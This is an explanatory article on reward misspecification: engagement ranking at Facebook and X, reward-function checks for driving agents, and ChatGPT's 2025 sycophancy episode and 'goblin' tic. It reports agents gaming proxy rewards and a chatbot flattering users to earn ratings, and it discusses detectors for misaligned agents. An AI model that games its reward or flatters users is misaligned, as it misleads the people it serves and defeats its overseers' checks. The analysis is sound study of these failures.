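Facebook earns nearly all its revenue by selling its users' attention to advertisers. If the company simply wanted engagement, the formula worked roughly as intended, and the outrage was a side effect of a deliberate choice rather than of a wrong target.

The documents contain no sign that anybody wanted an angrier feed, and the November 2018 memo warned that the incentives did not appear to match the company's mission. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but did not understand how the change might backfire. A company can want both satisfied users and more engagement, and sincerely believe that one measure serves both.

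Facebook's choice of target looks accidental at launch, but that explanation is weaker for the period after staff reported the problem. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on it, proposed extending the downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) fix beyond political and health posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was therefore using MSI to decide whether to fix MSI, and a fix that gave less credit for comments and reshares could easily fail that test, however much it improved the feed. Keeping the formula largely intact for the two years after launch was a business decision.

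Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some had been growing for decades. That is true, but the staff had made a narrower claim about which posts the feed rewarded.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. Ranking a feed by engagement uses revealed preferences as a guide to value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Twitter, now X, without the company's help in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

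In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023, preprint) recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order so that participants could not tell which tweets the algorithm had chosen. For each tweet, they asked about its politics, the emotions it expressed, the emotions it caused and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable responses.

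The researchers calculated each person's average answer for the algorithm's tweets and subtracted that person's average for the recent tweets. The table gives the mean differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's averages for the recent tweets varied.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
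| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposite political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were even angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and people wanted them less than the recent political tweets. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at those tests would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm.

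Both sets of tweets came mainly from the same person's Twitter network, so people's choices about whom to follow are unlikely to explain the result, though the algorithm also influences those choices over time. The figures for hostility and partisanship are harder to interpret because the researchers entered zero for every tweet that a participant considered non-political. A set with more political tweets could therefore score higher even if those tweets were no more hostile. When GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets separately, its results were similar to the participants'. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

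Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two sets of tweets.

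Stated preferences are a proxy too, and ranking by them could show people fewer opposing views. The researchers found a partial remedy in breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, which sharply reduced hostility without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. This part of the study was exploratory, and about half of the tweets available for re-ranking had come from the engagement algorithm. With millions of posts to choose from, a platform might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see.

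Some economists would trust what people do more than what they say, because people are tempted to give respectable answers in surveys. That could explain part of the gap for political tweets, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Facebook users told the company that their feeds had got worse.

### Surveys, comparison groups and outside audits

User surveys are the simplest way to find this kind of error, because the platform can ask users about the intended goal. Facebook's surveys showed a decline within months of the launch. But few users answer surveys, so companies often train a model to predict the answers and add the prediction to the ranking. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already do this, and that it sometimes increases user retention. A platform that uses predicted survey answers in its ranking needs a different survey to check whether the feed has improved.

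A company can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the older ranking for months or years and compare them with other users. Ordinary A/B tests are often too short for this, because people take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, according to research cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Facebook tested its safety measures in a similar way, by switching them off for some users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts.

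Comparing users with a group that keeps the old ranking can understate the harm done by the new one. When the Polish party made its posts more negative, it did so for all its followers, including any who still had the old ranking, so both groups would have seen angrier posts. Complaints from publishers and parties were useful for this reason, despite their self-interest.

Outside researchers can audit a feed through browser extensions, as Milli and colleagues did. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used this method to study 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They asked people how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and had a language model identify those values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation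 of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may help to explain this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they replied to a wider range, perhaps to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post therefore brings more posts of the same kind. They have not tested this causally, and their evidence on replies is limited because replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the 961 actions they analysed.

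### Experiments that changed the feed

These audits describe what a feed contains, but not how it affects people over time. In large experiments around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, reduced reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

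Results from X are less uniform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. It did not change affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. According to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), the study involved nearly 5,000 people, and the effects persisted after users returned to the chronological feed.

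The longest of these experiments tested five rankings that researchers designed to improve on engagement-based ranking. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans, including a control group, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, a second did the same and also demoted toxic posts, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

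Together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and publishers had no reason to change what they wrote to suit a few thousand people, so a platform-wide change might have a larger effect.

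Someone's feed can fill with posts they would rather not see without changing their politics, so small effects on polarisation don't show whether engagement is a good measure of value. The experiment's other results are more relevant to Facebook's stated aim in 2018 of improving well-being. The new rankings, which experts had chosen for their social benefits, had no detectable effect on well-being, and people who used them reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms than the control group did.

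## Checking reward functions for self-driving cars before they are used

An engineer can check much of a self-driving car's reward function on paper before training a car with it. The function is a list of weighted terms, such as points for speed and a penalty for collisions. Facebook also used weights, but it learned what they rewarded only after it had changed the feed. The car in the Cruise crash followed a rule for pulling over that was already in its software, whereas a car trained by reinforcement learning works out its own way of driving. Its reward function determines how much risk of a crash is worth taking to reach the destination.

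### Eight checks on 19 research papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The papers described experiments, many of them in simulators, not the software of cars on the road. The team studied ten of the papers in detail, wrote to their authors for missing information, and then applied eight checks.

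| What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results, with no safeguard | 13 of 19 papers had such rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Trips ranked differently from how people would rank them | 7 of 9 functions scored a crash above staying parked |
| More crash risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that trained agents have found | One mild case |
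| Important outcomes left out | No count |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of the 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. For example, a reward that ignores passengers' comfort may produce harsh braking, and one that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice.

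The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. The team could make the comparison for only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision seemed impossible in the tenth function's task.

One function that failed, published by Liang and colleagues in 2018, gave the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. Driving half of a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h earned 18,000 points. The function deducted 100 points for hitting another vehicle, which the car could earn back in less than 0.2 seconds, and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane. A car that drove halfway, spent a second in the oncoming lane and crashed therefore scored 16,900, compared with 0 for a car that stayed parked.

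This function's fault was that setting off always scored better than staying put, even if a crash was certain. It did not reward crashing itself. A complete trip scored 36,000, and a crash ended the trip, so the car lost the points it could still have earned.

### Calculating the acceptable crash risk

For the two functions that passed the ranking check, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. One of them, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing road junctions, subtracted 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and added 1 point for reaching the other side.

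| Outcome | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

If p is the probability of a crash, the two choices are equal when

p × (−10.1) + (1 − p) × 0.8 = −1

This simplifies to 10.9p = 1.8, so p is about 0.165. Under this reward, a car should drive whenever its chance of crashing is below 16.5%, or about one crash in six crossings.

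At that level of risk, the car makes (1 − p)/p ≈ 5.06 successful crossings for every crash, and the crash adds half a crossing. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels roughly 5.56 × 20 = 111 metres per crash.

The other function, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, allows a crash every 1.02 km. (The appendix by Knox and colleagues gives −515.71 as its total for a crash, but this is evidently a misprint. The formula beside it gives about −2,342, which does lead to 1.02 km.)

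For comparison, the team used police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre. It multiplied their risk by 37 to estimate the risk for a drunk driver of that age. The human figures in the next table are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Driver or reward function | Distance per crash |
|---|---|
| Junction function | 0.11 km |
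| LeTS-Drive function | 1.02 km |
| Drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 | about 2,000 km |
| All drivers aged 16 and 17 | about 75,000 km |

The comparison is rough because junctions are more dangerous than most stretches of road and many minor collisions are never reported to the police. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap. To match the teenagers' crash rate, the car would have to make about 3.75 million successful crossings per crash. Each success earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the penalty for a crash would have to be about 6.75 million points instead of 10.

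Researchers choose small penalties for crashes because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and with a penalty of millions it may learn only to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money to give designers a basis for choosing the weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020.

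### Why small helpful rewards cause large faults

The result of a drive is known only at the end, perhaps after thousands of decisions, so an agent rewarded only for arriving has little to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results, which is called reward shaping. In the papers, designers rewarded agents for overtaking or keeping away from other cars, and penalised them for changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane or, in one case, having the turn signal on.

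These hints are reasonable, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In the mild loophole from the table, a car in a racing game kept to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line.

Small rewards also add up. A car that receives a reward ten times a second collects 600 in a minute, while a collision penalty applies only once. A designer who compares the penalty with the reward for a single step can easily think the penalty is large enough. All seven functions that scored the crash above staying parked used shaping, and the two that passed did not. This doesn't prove that shaping was the cause, because much of the reward that outweighed the crash was for speed or distance, which partly measure real progress, though these rewards add up in the same way.

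There are safe ways to shape a reward. The best known, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, gives every situation a value Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

bonus = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose Φ is the number of metres the car has covered towards its destination, and the car receives a bonus equal to each change in Φ. Halfway through a one-kilometre trip, it has collected 500 points. When the trip ends, in arrival or a crash, Φ returns to 0 and the car loses those points. Driving in circles also gains nothing. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonuses add up to zero on every trip. They give the agent immediate feedback on its progress but cannot change which trip scores best.

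To use this method, a designer has to write down the true reward separately from the hints. None of the eight shaped functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail were separated this way, and only two of the eight papers acknowledged the shaping.

### How practitioners design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched as 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, designed a reward for a task much simpler than driving. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

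Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward function that just gave 1 point for every step without hunger, but 97% of participants added shaping. On average they tried about four reward functions, adjusting the numbers after seeing how the agent did.

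To separate faults in the reward from faults in the learning, the researchers computed the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and measured how well it met the goal. For 53% of the rewards, this behaviour fell short in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best strategy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values looks sensible. Eating earns 0.7 points a step more than drinking until thirst returns after about ten steps, so a meal gains roughly 7 points. But the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent loses about 1 point a step walking back when it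 could have earned 0.3 a step by drinking, a difference of nearly 12 points over the walk.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The researchers who designed reward functions for driving may have made the same mistake when they set their collision penalties.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure overstates the problem somewhat. A discarded reward counted as better if it averaged at least four more steps without hunger out of 200, which is a small margin. The researchers had also promised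 to test each reward with the participant's own algorithm, so participants had no reason to design for other algorithms.

A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. All of this evidence comes from one toy task, but designing rewards by trial and error is common elsewhere, and 92% of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey said they had designed their latest reward that way.

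### More capable agents and a blocked motorway ramp

A faulty reward may do little harm until an agent becomes capable enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including a motorway with cars joining from a ramp. The agent controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true reward was higher for shorter average journey times and less acceleration. In one version, the proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of all cars.

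Agents with small neural networks let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, 19 cars are on the motorway and one is joining. If it joins at 70 km/h and slows the others to 92, the average speed, which is the proxy, is 90.9 km/h. If it stops, the others drive at 100 and the average rises to 95, although one car never leaves the ramp.

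As the researchers increased the size of the network, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain point while the proxy kept rising. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the drop. Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward in more capable agents, and four of those five showed a sudden shift. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a good correlation early in training gave little protection against such a drop.

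Some of these results depend on how the researchers defined the true reward. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The more capable agent lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which many patients would consider a success.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compared an unknown agent with a smaller one that people had already checked. At regular intervals, the detector measured how differently the two agents would act in the same situation, using one of two standard measures of distance between probability distributions. It then took the average or the range of these distances.

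The table gives each detector's AUC, the measure from the pneumonia study, for ranking harmful agents above acceptable ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Average distance, Jensen–Shannon | Average distance, Hellinger | Range of distances, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, speed measured only near the junction | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
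| Ramp, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector was reliable across all the tasks. When speed replaced journey time, the two that used averages were barely better than guessing. The figures are also uncertain, because each task had only 10 to 23 agents and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. A more basic limitation is that the detectors measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is, so they would also flag an agent that had found a better way to drive.

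### Automatic checks and rewards written by language models

Three years after the eight checks appeared, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions for driving. It describes some of the checks as impractical to do by hand, such as deciding whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour anywhere in a complex traffic environment, and calls for software that generates critical situations automatically.

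*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the ranking check into a score for how closely a reward function's ranking matches a person's. The score depends on the person's answers, so a bad reward function could score high if the person misjudges which driving is safer.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that use them this way on simulated robots. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent with each one, and the model revises the best one based on the results. In one run, where a robot arm had to press a button, all eight of the model's reward functions passed the checks before training, but the success rates of the agents trained with them ranged from 0% to 89%.

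One of these systems, CARD, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and checks whether a new reward function scores the successes above the failures. This is the same ranking check as before, but nobody has to invent the examples. It covers only failures that have already happened, and it needs a correct record of which attempts succeeded.

A high score on a benchmark's own reward does not always mean that the robot did the task properly. On tests of walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters said all nine moved unnaturally. Researchers also wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

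Only two people rated the recordings, both of them among the paper's authors, though few would disagree with them about the hopping. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for assistive care, where force matters but isn't visible on video. The models that some systems use to evaluate results from video have the same limitation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving these models the relevant measurements, such as speed.

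### What needs a calculation and what needs a trial

Calculation works well for outcomes that people can name in advance, especially rare or dangerous ones. A company would have to drive a car about 225,000 km without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less than once in 75,000 km. The calculation for the junction function needed only three totals and an equation. It shows what crash rate the reward would allow, though it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash.

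The same kind of calculation could have exposed the motorway proxy if somebody had thought of a car that stops on the ramp. Trials are useful because agents find behaviour that nobody has thought of. When an agent behaves badly in a trial, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing its estimated total reward with the total for the same trip without the bad behaviour. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If it scores lower, the agent may just need more or better training.

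The choice of trials matters too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks driving situations likely to reveal faults in a reward, and it worked better than picking the situations that looked hardest. In one case, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles. Designers can learn little about a different agent, even from well-chosen trials. They often train the final agent for longer than the ones they used to tune the reward, so they need to repeat the trials with that agent, and again whenever they change the algorithm or enlarge the network.

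## Flattery and goblins from faulty reward signals in ChatGPT

An engineer can calculate on paper how many points a driving reward gives for a crash, but a chatbot's rewards are harder to check this way, because many come from people's ratings or from other models, and nobody can list all the answers a chatbot might give. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has twice picked up unwanted habits from such rewards. In April 2025, an update made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. From November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often, and the company published an explanation only at the end of April 2026.

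Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has not published the reward signals, their weights or the underlying data. OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of the goblins, but there is a partial outside check on the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and it differs from the company's account on one important point.

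### How several reward signals add up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. If the total reward is a weighted sum of these signals, it resembles a post's score in Facebook's feed.

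The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user, whether by flattery or by endorsing their doubts, anger and rash plans.

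Adding a new reward signal can weaken an old one's influence even if nobody changes the old one's weight. In an invented example, a user wants to spend their savings on a shop that sells only odd socks. The model could warn frankly that the shop will have few customers, or flatter the user by calling the plan brilliant.

| Signal | Weight | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
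| Thumbs ratings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Warm tone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The totals depend on which signals the developers switch on.

| Signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal and thumbs ratings | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Main signal and warm tone | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All three | 1.16 | 1.22 |

If a developer tested the two new signals separately, the frank answer would win both times. With both switched on, the flattering answer wins, even though the main signal has the same weight and still scores the frank answer higher. Training repeats such comparisons many times, so even a narrow lead can change the model's habits.

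Something similar may have happened in the real update, which combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The two explanations are compatible. In the invented example, any weight above 0.6 on the thumbs ratings would put the flattering answer ahead even without the third signal.

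Part of the problem is that people usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have tried the advice. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with advice that soon turns out badly, but less with flattery that keeps a user satisfied for months. Using engagement to rank Facebook's feed has the same problem.

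### What the checks before launch measured

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The table combines the company's account with details from the Times investigation.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
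| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | Impressions of experienced staff who talked to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | No such test in the launch process | None |

The A/B tests were the least able to expose this fault because they used thumbs ratings to judge a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn better thumbs ratings, so they were not an independent measure. Users coming back each day is also a doubtful sign of value. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, and unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it is a reason not to treat frequent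 use as proof that users are better off.

The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI had already written the goal of avoiding sycophancy into its Model Spec, but did not test for sycophancy before launch. Its researchers were working on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

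The expert testers provided the one independent measure, and accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test reports left out what staff said in the channel. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI staff had identified the specific problem before the launch, rather than only sensing that something was wrong.

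OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. He was plainly right in hindsight, but experts can also dislike a change that users have good reasons to want, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. The testers could have turned their doubt into a measurement by giving the old and new models the same 200 bad plans, hiding which model wrote which answer, and counting how often each one praised the plan. This would probably have taken a few days at most.

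### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

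The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. The average user may still have liked the update, and if so, a longer A/B test with the same measures would also have favoured it. In the public complaints, people quoted the absurd answers and explained what was wrong with them, which was information the ratings lacked.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would now announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It also acknowledged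 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

The rollback removed only the worst of the flattery. The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly criticized it along with other recent updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better than older ones at mathematics, science and coding. An older model would have flattered less, but OpenAI had no quick way to combine that with the March version's improvements.

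### Flattery in later models

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. (These figures come from the card's table; its running text swaps the first two.) In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

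These are large improvements, but the sycophancy score was now part of the target. A model could learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects, for example by dropping the word "brilliant" while still endorsing the sock shop. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the decline in obvious flattery as welcome but raises the concern that training against specific behaviour will eventually leave a subtler kind that users do not notice. The A/B figures are better evidence than the fixed test because they come from real conversations, but they would also miss subtle flattery if OpenAI used a similar scorer for both.

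Outside tests also found improvements, but they dealt mainly with mental health and do not show how GPT-5 responds to an ordinary bad business plan. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but gave weaker answers to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

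Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI announced that it had made the model warmer, with phrases such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The April update had done well on daily use, among other measures, so OpenAI still had a commercial reason to prefer a more agreeable model.

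OpenAI's later safety reports look more closely at unhealthy attachment to the chatbot than at flattery itself. After an update on 3 October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of tests for emotional reliance. It also reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted in conversations with distressed users. A harder test followed, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of answers that complied with the policy on emotional reliance:

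| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these results don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 still shows that a later model can lose improvements made in an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.6 card's table of contents lists no separate sycophancy test, so readers cannot tell from it whether the large reduction reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

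### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less noticeable fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common.

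A large percentage increase in a rare word can still leave it rare, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. The investigators then split the mentions by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

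(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The split made it unlikely that the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, because the word should then have been spread more evenly. But the split could not show whether training was the cause, since an instruction to be playful might by itself lead the model to mention goblins. It also left a third of the mentions unexplained.

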